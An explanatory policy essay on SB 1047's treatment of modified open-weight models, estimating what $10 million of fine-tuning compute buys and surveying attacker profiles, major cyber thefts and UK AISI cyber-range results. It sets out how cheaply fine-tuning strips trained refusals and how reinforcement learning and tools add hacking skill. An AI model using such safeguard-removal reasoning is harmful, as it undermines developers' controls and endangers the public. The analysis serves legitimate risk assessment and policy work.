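# Can a developer guarantee that an AI model stays safe after bad actors spend ten million dollars modifying it?

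## What was the developer asked to promise?

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of very large artificial intelligence (AI) models. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February, both houses of the state legislature had passed it by the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. It would have applied to companies that spent more than $100 million on the computing power to train a single model. Before releasing such a model, a company would have had to assess whether the model could help cause mass deaths or enormous damage, and take care that it did not.

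The contested part of SB 1047 kept developers responsible for many altered versions of models they had published for anyone to download and modify. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would be liable for uses they did not control, and critics concluded that the bill demanded a guarantee no developer could give. That complaint is partly about technology and partly about the text of the bill. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions, and the wording on this point changed a good deal between them.

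### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

The behaviour of a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Engineers measure the computing this takes in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Anyone who has the finished weights and suitable hardware can run or change the model without asking its developer.

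The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts so that it drafts better ones. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use the same procedure. Malicious fine-tuning is fine-tuning meant to make a model comply with harmful requests or become better at harmful tasks.

The most common safeguard against harmful use is the trained refusal. A model that has learned from much of the internet may have picked up dangerous material, so its developer trains it to decline certain requests. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version of the bill, quotes testimony in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a United States Senate subcommittee that his company improves its models'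 behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this technique, people judge the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer.

Such a refusal is a tendency the model learned in training. It is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do, not in a separate safeguard, so more training can change it.

This is why the form of release matters. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. (The bill's drafters wrote "open-source", but the weights are what matter here.) A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and people use it over the internet. The developer of a hosted model can filter its inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model altogether. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the weights stay on those servers and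 the developer can refuse any fine-tuning job. The developer of an open-weight model has none of these options once someone downloads it, because that person runs a private copy and chooses which filters to use, if any.

Bad actors can easily alter open tools, but independent experts can also examine them, which they cannot do with closed tools. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out this safety benefit of openness in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), its analysis for a June 18 hearing.

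### Which models, and which harms

SB 1047 applied to "covered models." Under the final text, until 2027, these were models whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. Wiener said in the spring of 2024 that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of that threshold, so the bill was aimed at future models. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the FLOP threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have been adjusted only for inflation.

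The harms were extreme as well. The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical harm that a model, or a modified version of it, might cause or "materially enable":

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model conducted the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
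- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a human would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The drafters put no number on "mass casualties", but they set the threshold for damage at $500 million. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported the bill, complained that this figure was remarkably high and that testers would find it extremely hard to judge beforehand whether a model could cause that much damage. This is a fair worry, because a test can show that a model finds a flaw in a piece of software, but estimating the damage in dollars from that result is much harder.

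The definition excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. The second was harm from combining the model with other software, if the model contributed nothing material to the result. The third was harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled.

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin explained how two of these exclusions were supposed to work. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. If a model turned obscure virology papers into a usable plan for a weapon, the harm would count, because an ordinary person could not have done that from public sources. If a bad actor turned a safe model into a dangerous one, the original developer would be liable only if the model had materially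 helped. The developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

Together, the exclusions limit the developer's responsibility to roughly marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. Earlier versions applied the same idea more crudely, counting only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly committee pointed out that, under that wording, the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree could deny responsibility by arguing that he could just as easily have used a knife himself.

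### From "reasonably exclude" to "reasonable care"

The March 20 version centered on a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability, meaning the ability to enable harms much like those above. The developer had to allow a margin for safety and consider what people might do to the model after training. It also had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

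One clause made this promise very demanding, because it counted a capability even if it would never have appeared without fine-tuning and other modifications by third-party experts who set out to demonstrate it. The promise therefore had to cover how the model would perform after skilled people had modified it, even if it refused dangerous requests on the day of release or was bad at dangerous tasks. The clause set no limit on how much work those people could do. In the text of April 16, which kept the clause, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) treated any modified copy of a model as a derivative, whatever the modification had cost, and excluded only models that somebody had trained entirely independently.

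Industry groups led by the Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, arguing that a developer had to make the determination before training but could not test a model that did not yet exist. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the groups had misread the bill. Before training, a developer had only to determine *whether it could* make a positive safety determination, and the committee expected that most developers could not. A developer that could not was still allowed to train its model, but it had to guard the model against theft and unsafe modification, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and test the finished model. It could then release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained that someone would use the model or a derivative of it to cause a critical harm.

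The April 16 amendments renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". Developers "may" seek the exemption, whereas the earlier text said they "shall" consider the determination. The new name was more accurate, because a developer who could vouch for its model even in expert hands was exempt from most of the bill's duties, while all other developers had to meet them.

Amendments on June 5 softened the standard. The amended *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", which it defined as a standard that "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The same amendments introduced the $100 million threshold and a first limit on derivatives. If somebody fine-tuned a model with more than 25 percent of the computing used in its original training, the result no longer counted as the original developer's derivative.

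Two weeks later, the Assembly committee rewrote the bill again. It removed the limited duty exemption and the clause on third-party experts, and replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed amount of compute. Until 2027, the original developer would remain responsible for copies fine-tuned with up to 3×10^25 FLOP. Above that amount, whoever did the fine-tuning would be responsible. Wiener accepted the changes at the hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript.

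The committee was uneasy about its own rule, under which the original developer would be "responsible for guaranteeing the safety" of a model through fine-tuning that used nearly a third of the original training compute. "It is not clear that this is possible," it wrote. As a rough comparison, it cited leaked figures of doubtful reliability, according to which OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's own guidance was that a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or some 200,000 tokens. The first number is 65 million times the second. The comparison shows that the committee set its limit very far above the point at which fine-tuning starts to have an effect. It does not show that 200,000 tokens make a safe model dangerous, since the change in behaviour may be only a change of tone.

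The last major changes came in August. According to Calvin's overview, they replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. Reasonable care is a familiar standard from negligence law, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The changes also removed the penalty of perjury and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. In the final text, these penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, in addition to damages.

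### Where the ten million dollars came from

The $10 million figure also dates from August. According to Calvin, it was meant to protect people who build on open models. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model would not be a "developer" and would have no obligations, and no agency could change this rule.

The $10 million figure was a minimum. Responsibility passed to the fine-tuner only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 FLOP *and* cost more than $10 million, so the original developer could still be responsible for more expensive modifications. Suppose a model sat exactly on the bill's thresholds, so that 10^26 FLOP cost $100 million. At that price, $10 million buys only 10^25 FLOP, and 3×10^25 FLOP cost $30 million. The original developer would have stayed responsible for fine-tuning that cost up to $30 million. The $10 million minimum would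 begin to matter only when computing became about three times cheaper. After that, someone who had spent less than $10 million would not become a developer, however far prices fell.

Read literally, the final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning stayed within 3×10^25 FLOP and cost *more* than $10 million, so the clause would cover a copy altered for $15 million but not one altered for $50,000. This looks like a drafting error. Calvin made no exception for cheap modifications when he described the bad actor who modifies a safe model. The final text's testing rules made no such exception either. They required developers to describe how their tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that expressly included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. On the sponsor's understanding, then, the original developer was responsible for every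 modification costing less than $10 million.

The drafters conceded that a developer could not shut down copies it did not control. In April, a "full shutdown" had meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the possession of "a person", which, on a broad reading, meant every downloaded copy in the world. In the final text, it meant stopping only the training and the models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The duty to prevent unauthorised access had the same limit. But the limit did not apply to the duty to take reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm, or to the ban on releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause such harm. Its use elsewhere in the text suggests that the drafters left it out of these two provisions deliberately.

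### The veto

Governor Newsom (2024) did not mention fine-tuning or derivatives in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He objected mainly to which models the bill regulated. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller and specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about where the technology was heading.

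In his statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models, and in 2025 Wiener introduced a successor bill, SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). The veto therefore left open whether developers can answer for modified models.

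### No version demanded a guarantee

No version of SB 1047 that set a standard for modified models required certainty, so the critics were wrong about the text. The spring versions came closest, with the phrase "reasonably exclude the possibility" and the threat of perjury, but that standard applied only to developers claiming an exemption, and the committee in charge expected most developers to go without one. The June versions explicitly disclaimed certainty. The August version changed the main duty to one of taking proper care, so a developer who had done so would not be in breach merely because something went wrong. The word "guaranteeing" appears in the Assembly committee's commentary, but not in any duty the bill imposed.

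The critics still had a point. Each of these versions required a developer to withhold a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, including the risk from what others might do with modified copies. How much risk is unreasonable is a separate legal dispute. Whatever the answer, a developer must be able to defend the factual claim that the risk from modified copies is low enough, and careful paperwork does not provide grounds for that claim.

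Such a claim has a standard shape. Call it an assurance claim:

> Attackers of kind A, with budget B, cannot use this model to cause harm H. The developer holds this with confidence C.

A guarantee is the case in which C is 100 percent. The claim gets easier or harder to defend as each variable changes. A developer may be nearly certain that a teenager with $100 cannot use a model to get a weapon, but have no idea whether a team of specialists with $10 million could. Asking whether "the model is safe" without specifying the variables therefore combines several different questions.

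The drafters of SB 1047 never wrote the claim out, but their successive texts imply values for it.

| | April 2024 | June 2024, after the Assembly committee | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone, including third-party experts trying to bring out the capability | Anyone who modifies the model | Anyone who modifies the model |
| Budget | No limit | Fine-tuning up to 3×10^25 FLOP | Fine-tuning up to at least $10 million of computing |
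| Harm | Hazardous capability: mass casualties from certain weapons, or $500 million of damage | Critical harm, except through publicly accessible information | Critical harm, with three exclusions |
| Confidence | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" (for the exemption) | "Reasonable assurance", short of practical certainty | "Reasonable care", and no "unreasonable risk" |

The rest of the argument concerns the promise in the August column. The $10 million covered only computing, not salaries, data or laboratory equipment, so an attacker who spent the full amount on fine-tuning might be running a far larger operation overall. The figure also applied only to fine-tuning. A model connected to tools or combined with other software would still be a derivative, however much that work cost.

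The budget is also per attacker. Calvin explained that nobody would take on obligations without personally doing the full threshold amount of fine-tuning. Several people could therefore work on the same model in turn, spend more than $10 million between them and leave the original developer responsible throughout. Even when attackers work separately, their numbers matter. Suppose that each attacker has an independent chance p of success, and that n of them try. The chance that at least one succeeds is

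1 − (1 − p)^n

If a thousand attackers each have an independent one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. This figure is only an illustration, because real attackers are not independent. They read the same papers and fail for the same reasons. But a developer who is 99.9 percent confident that any one attacker will fail may be much less confident that all of them will, and an open-weight release gives all of them access to the model.

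Confidence is the variable that the drafters left vaguest. They gave no number for it in any version.

### Three ways the claim could be true

To cause a critical harm by modifying a model, an attacker needs access to the weights, a modification that works, and a modified model capable enough to make the difference between failing and succeeding. An assurance claim is true if at least one of these is out of the attacker's reach. The final text of SB 1047 included a duty for each.

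Before release, developers had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. If it would be useless for such purposes even after $10 million of fine-tuning, its refusals hardly matter. The relevant capability is what the model can do after an attacker has modified it, so testing only the released model is not enough.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, for derivatives as well as for the model itself. One possible safeguard is to make the weights resist modification. The model may still have the dangerous capability, but the safeguard survives the attacker's efforts or fails only once the model has become useless. Researchers call this property tamper resistance, and it is a matter of degree. Under SB 1047, a safeguard that costs $1,000 to remove and one that costs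 $1 million would both be inadequate, since an attacker with $10 million can afford to remove either.

Alternatively, the attacker may be unable to get the weights. Developers had to protect covered models against unauthorised access and unsafe modification, including by "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled and well-funded intruders. This protection can work even for a model that is capable of great harm and has no tamper resistance, as long as nobody steals the weights and the developer polices any fine-tuning it sells. The developer of an open-weight model loses this option on release and must base the whole claim on the other two.

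## What does ten million dollars of modification buy?

SB 1047 counted only the cost of the fine-tuner's computing, at average market prices for cloud computing, so $10 million converts easily into an amount of training. That is far more than an attacker needs to remove a model's refusals, but far less than it takes to train a leading model from scratch. Whether it is enough to make a model dangerous depends on what the attacker wants to change.

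### From dollars to FLOP

Developers train large models on graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that cloud companies rent out by the hour. The computing a budget pays for is

> FLOP = (dollars ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × effective FLOP per second

where 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The last term is an average over the whole job. It is well below the chip's advertised speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training since 2023, has an advertised peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second in a common training format. A well-run job might average 40 percent of that, or 4×10^14.

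An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour in the week to November 28, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, $10 million pays for about 3.4 million chip-hours, or a thousand H100s running for 141 days. Those chip-hours provide about 4.9×10^24 FLOP.

However, H100 rentals have no single market price. EconoTimes reported in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. At those prices, ten million dollars buys 5.3×10^24 and 4.1×10^24 FLOP, respectively. At $2 an hour, which some customers on longer contracts were paying early in 2026, it buys 5 million chip-hours, or about 7×10^24 FLOP. The range is therefore about 4×10^24 to 7×10^24 FLOP, and 5×10^24 is a reasonable working figure.

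Renting newer chips does not currently buy more computation per dollar. EconoTimes put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour, more than three times the price of an H100, but the B200 is only a little over twice as fast at the same arithmetic.

The price of renting an H100 has not fallen steadily, so the budget has not bought much more computation every year. In the third quarter of 2024, when the legislature passed the bill, the H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stood at $4.44 an hour, so $10 million paid for about 3.2×10^24 FLOP. The index had fallen to $2.79 by July 2025, then stayed close to that level until at least March 2026. Demand has since pushed some prices up. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive said in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of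 the company's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Better training methods also lower the cost of a given capability, so a budget can achieve more even when chips don't get cheaper.

### How much training is that?

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Ten million dollars therefore buys about a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-4, and about 5 percent of the 10^26 FLOP at which SB 1047 began to apply.

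Some complete models have reportedly cost less than $10 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training its open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, or $8.2 million at $2.95, both within the budget.

An attacker with $10 million would not necessarily have been able to produce DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's figure covered the final training run, but not salaries or the earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. A newcomer would also have to pay for mistakes that DeepSeek had already made. Open-weight models appeal to attackers mainly because anyone who downloads the finished weights avoids nearly all of these costs and can spend the whole $10 million on modifying the model.

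To see how much change that allows, it helps to convert FLOP into tokens of training text. A standard approximation is

> compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. Many recent models use only some of their weights, called active weights, for any one token. Each active weight requires about two operations when the model makes a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per active weight, for a total of about six.

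DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Dividing this by the reported chip-hours gives an effective speed of about 3.3×10^14 FLOP per second per chip, so the 4×10^14 used above is slightly high but realistic.

With 4.9×10^24 FLOP, an attacker could train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on another 22 trillion tokens, more than its original training used. The same compute would cover about 8 trillion tokens for a model with 100 billion active parameters, and about 2 trillion for one with 400 billion. Few people who fine-tune a model have close to 2 trillion tokens of useful data, so for most purposes an attacker would run out of data before running out of money.

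### The bill's two thresholds

The original developer would have stayed responsible until the fine-tuning passed both of the bill's thresholds. At these prices, that responsibility would have extended to the cost of 3×10^25 FLOP, which is about $42 million at $2 an hour and about $61 million at the November 2026 price of $2.95. Both figures are above the $30 million implied by the bill, because computing costs more than the thresholds assume.

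Supporters of the bill expected the dollar threshold to become the binding one quickly. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, presumed that 3×10^25 FLOP would cost less than $10 million by January 2027. That would require renting an H100 for about 48 cents an hour. Training in a lower-precision number format can at best double the chip's speed, and the compute would still cost about $31 million.

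The $10 million limit would therefore not yet have determined who was responsible. Someone could have spent $50 million fine-tuning a covered model in November 2026, and the original developer would still have been responsible for the result. From 2027, the state agency could have made the two limits match by lowering the fine-tuning threshold to about 5×10^24 FLOP. Until then, a developer that prepared for a $10 million attack would have prepared for one about a sixth the size of the largest for which the bill held it responsible.

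### What the attacker can change

Removing refusals is the cheapest modification, because the model already has the relevant knowledge and skill and only has to stop refusing. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens. According to the OpenAI guidance cited by the Assembly committee, a model's behaviour begins to change with one fiftieth of that amount. The job takes 6×10^18 FLOP, or about four chip-hours, and costs about $12. Real jobs cost more, since a model of this size does not fit on one chip and first attempts often fail. But even if the job cost $12,000, a thousand times as much, it would use only about 0.1% of the $10 million budget. Published attacks have also cost a tiny fraction of that budget.

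Removing a model's refusals does not make it more capable. If it never learned how to do something dangerous, it will now give wrong answers instead of refusing. An attacker who wants correct answers has to add the missing capability.

One option is to add knowledge by training the model on more text. Training the same model on ten billion tokens, roughly the length of 75,000 books, costs about $12,000, so computing is still not the obstacle. The attacker also has to find the right text and be able to tell good technical material from bad. Some of the knowledge that matters is not in any text, and more computing does not produce a written version of it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, draws on studies of weapons programmes which found that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people acquire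 by doing the work, was a binding constraint.

Training a skill is more expensive. The attacker uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and further training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. DeepSeek reported spending about $294,000 on computing to turn DeepSeek-V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. That was about 5 percent of what it said V3 had cost, and the figure again left out research and staff. Zhang puts the cost of large-scale malicious fine-tuning of open models much higher, at $1 million to $10 million, citing OpenAI's 2025 tests of its own open-weight models. Having $10 million rather than $10,000 makes a real difference for this kind of modification.

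Training a model through scored practice works best when scoring is quick and easy. A computer can check in seconds whether software runs or a password opens a file, so a model can practise such tasks millions of times. Checking whether a laboratory procedure works means carrying it out in a laboratory, which may take days. The same $10 million therefore probably adds more to a model's skill at hacking than to its skill at making weapons. This is an inference from how the training works, and a good simulation of the laboratory task would weaken it.

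The attacker can also leave the weights alone and give the model tools, such as a search engine, a program for running code, or software that divides a long task among several copies of the model. The main costs are the engineers' time and the computing needed to run the system. Spending more on running a model can also improve the results. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they could use more tokens. In April 2026 the hosted version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $3 per million tokens of output. At that rate $10 million buys more than 3 trillion tokens, although an attacker with a private copy would face different costs.

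None of this spending would have counted towards the bill's $10 million. An attacker could spend almost all of that on reinforcement learning, use the small remainder to remove the refusals, and then spend another $10 million running the modified model with tools.

### What the price leaves out

Computing may not be the largest cost. If a fine-tuning project employs ten specialists for a year at $400,000 each, they cost $4 million. The remaining $6 million has to cover computing and also pay people to write training examples, judge the model's answers and build a scoring system.

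The bill valued computing at market prices, whatever the fine-tuner had paid, so a government with its own data centre or a thief using somebody else's cloud account could do $10 million worth of fine-tuning for much less. Zhang puts the purchase price of an H100 at about $40,000, so $10 million would buy 250 of them, ignoring servers and electricity. These would take about eighteen months to do as much computing as the same money would rent, but no cloud company would be watching the attacker.

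The bill would not have required cloud companies to vet a customer who bought only $10 million of computing. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, they would have had to run know-your-customer checks on anyone using enough computing to train a covered model. Even the lower threshold, for a model that became covered through fine-tuning, was 3×10^25 FLOP, about six times what $10 million buys.

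### Who could spend it?

Zhang's taxonomy describes potential attackers by what they have and can do, rather than by labels such as "terrorist" or "well-resourced". It has six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The first three columns below come from Zhang. The last column applies the taxonomy to someone who spends $10 million on fine-tuning, using the arithmetic above.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Needed for $10 million of fine-tuning |
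|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in existing interfaces | Redefines what is thought possible | At least the fourth of five tiers, where people change weights directly |
| Prior domain knowledge | None relevant to the harm | Intuitive mastery | Enough to choose material and judge results |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | Probably a group with defined roles |
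| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, purpose-built facilities | The lowest tier, which includes rented computing |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | The highest tier, once staff are included |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Several months, with a thousand chips |

Few groups have had ten million dollars to spend. Zhang based the financial tiers on what attackers have spent, in 2026 dollars. In one study Zhang used, nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost roughly $900,000. Ransomware campaigns by Conti, a criminal group that extorted money by locking victims' computers, cost between $1 million and $10 million. Zhang expects attackers with more than $10 million to be mostly states and groups with nearly the resources of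 a state, but calls this tier preliminary because there are so few cases.

One of those cases involved a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, rather than a state. It had spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin, and it had chemists and its own production facilities. When it released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, the attack killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than a group with such means might have hoped. Its money did not remove the practical difficulties, and a developer would need to know whether a capable model would have removed them.

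States are the best equipped to modify a model because they can hire specialists, own the chips and wait for results. But a state with an advanced weapons programme may gain the least from a modified open model, since it already employs experts and might train its own model. The modified model may add more risk in the hands of a group that has money but lacks expertise. Large criminal organisations may have both money and computing skill, but they usually want a profit, and a year of fine-tuning would delay it.

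Smaller attackers can lack other things, such as the skill to modify a model. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and can spend several months on the project. This person has less than $1,000 and has never changed a model's weights. Another example is a group of five criminals with between $50,000 and $1 million. They can build software around a model but know little about their targets and plan no more than a week ahead. They could afford to remove a model's refusals many times over, but would have to learn how or find someone who knows.

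The same is true of most of the terrorist plots in Zhang's data. At November 2026 prices, $50,000 is enough to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 40 billion tokens, several times the text in the 75,000 books above. Skill is the scarce resource for removing refusals or adding published knowledge, and a rule based on a budget of $10 million does little to identify who has it.

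Developers also have not agreed on what kind of attacker to plan for. Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of twelve companies and found attackers ranging from "a non-subject matter expert" to "well-resourced state actors". Only one policy, from Magic, which develops AI for writing software, gave the attacker's budget in dollars. It described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing to attack critical infrastructure. That is a tenth of the budget in SB 1047. Major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely published no such policies, although theirs are the models that outsiders can modify.

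Zhang's profiles are useful for designing tests, because a developer who uses them has to specify which attacker each test represents. They are less useful for estimating the total risk from an open-weight release, because attackers can use each other's work. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, which anyone can copy as easily as the original. If one well-funded group spends $10 million on a modification and publishes the result, the microbiologist with less than $1,000 can download it without having the money or skill needed to make it, and can use it if he can pay for the computing to run it.

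## What would it take for a modified model to cause losses of $500 million?

For a model that is good at hacking to cause $500 million in losses, somebody has to direct it at a victim with a weakness it can exploit, the defenders have to miss the attack or react too late, and the resulting damage has to be large enough. Researchers have measured models' hacking skill in some detail, but they know much less about these other conditions.

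Most of the evidence concerns cyberattacks. A rough way to think about the damage from a hacking campaign is

> damage = targets attempted × share breached × average damage per breach

An attacker can easily attempt more targets with a capable model by running many copies at once, and may also breach a larger share of them. The average damage per breach depends more on the victims, especially how much one stolen password gives access to and how quickly they can recover.

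### Attacks that passed $500 million

In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid malware in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that much of Ukrainian business used. The malware, called NotPetya, spread from computer to computer on its own and destroyed data at companies around the world. A White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. The hackers reached many companies by compromising only one supplier, and recovery was slow. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and lost up to $300 million.

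The two largest cryptocurrency thefts on record did not depend on spread. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange that holds its customers' digital coins. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz explain in *Cyber Heist* that Bybit relied on a free software product to protect those deposits. The hackers exploited this by tricking the chief executive into authorising a transaction that looked routine but gave them control.

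Binance, the largest crypto exchange, lost $6.3 billion on October 29, 2026. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it had also named in the Bybit case, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). According to Binance's account in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered installer. In September, hackers posing as recruiters persuaded another employee to open a malicious "assignment". On October 20, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two colleagues' devices, one of which had permission to deploy software. Nine days later, they used that permission to reach the wallets.

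The theft took months of preparation but happened quickly. Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* reports that 233 million units of one currency, XRP, left five wallets in four minutes. The loss was so large because one internal service could sign transactions worth billions of dollars.

The size of the loss also depends on what is subtracted from the amount stolen. Binance said that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, which leaves about $3.5 billion. It also replaced 98 percent of the missing assets, but largely with its own money, so the loss moved from customers to the company. All of these amounts are far above $500 million. But SB 1047 did not define damage, so for a theft closer to the threshold, the choice between gross and net damage could decide whether the law applied.

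An attack can also hit hundreds of sites and cause far less than $500 million in losses. On October 11, 2026, hackers overrode the temperature controls on commercial fridges and freezers across France. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports 700 targeted sites and at least 15 fires. The French authorities estimated the food losses in the tens of millions of euros, according to TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking*. If the total was €50 million, each site lost about €70,000, and the hackers would have needed to hit about 7,000 sites to cause €500 million of damage. They would have needed so many because each freezer holds a limited amount of food, unlike a cryptocurrency wallet, which can hold almost any amount of money.

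### How skilled are current models?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps in nine stages, including surveying the network, stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

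Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole chain. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

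In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone could produce a gap between three successes and six. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range simulating an attack on industrial equipment that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. In February, AISI had estimated from a separate set of shorter tasks that the length of task a model could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

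These results are for hosted models, and open-weight models trail them by some months. GLM-5.2, for example, did about as well on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model from November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easy targets because they had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that blocks malicious activity, and no planted route to the goal. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

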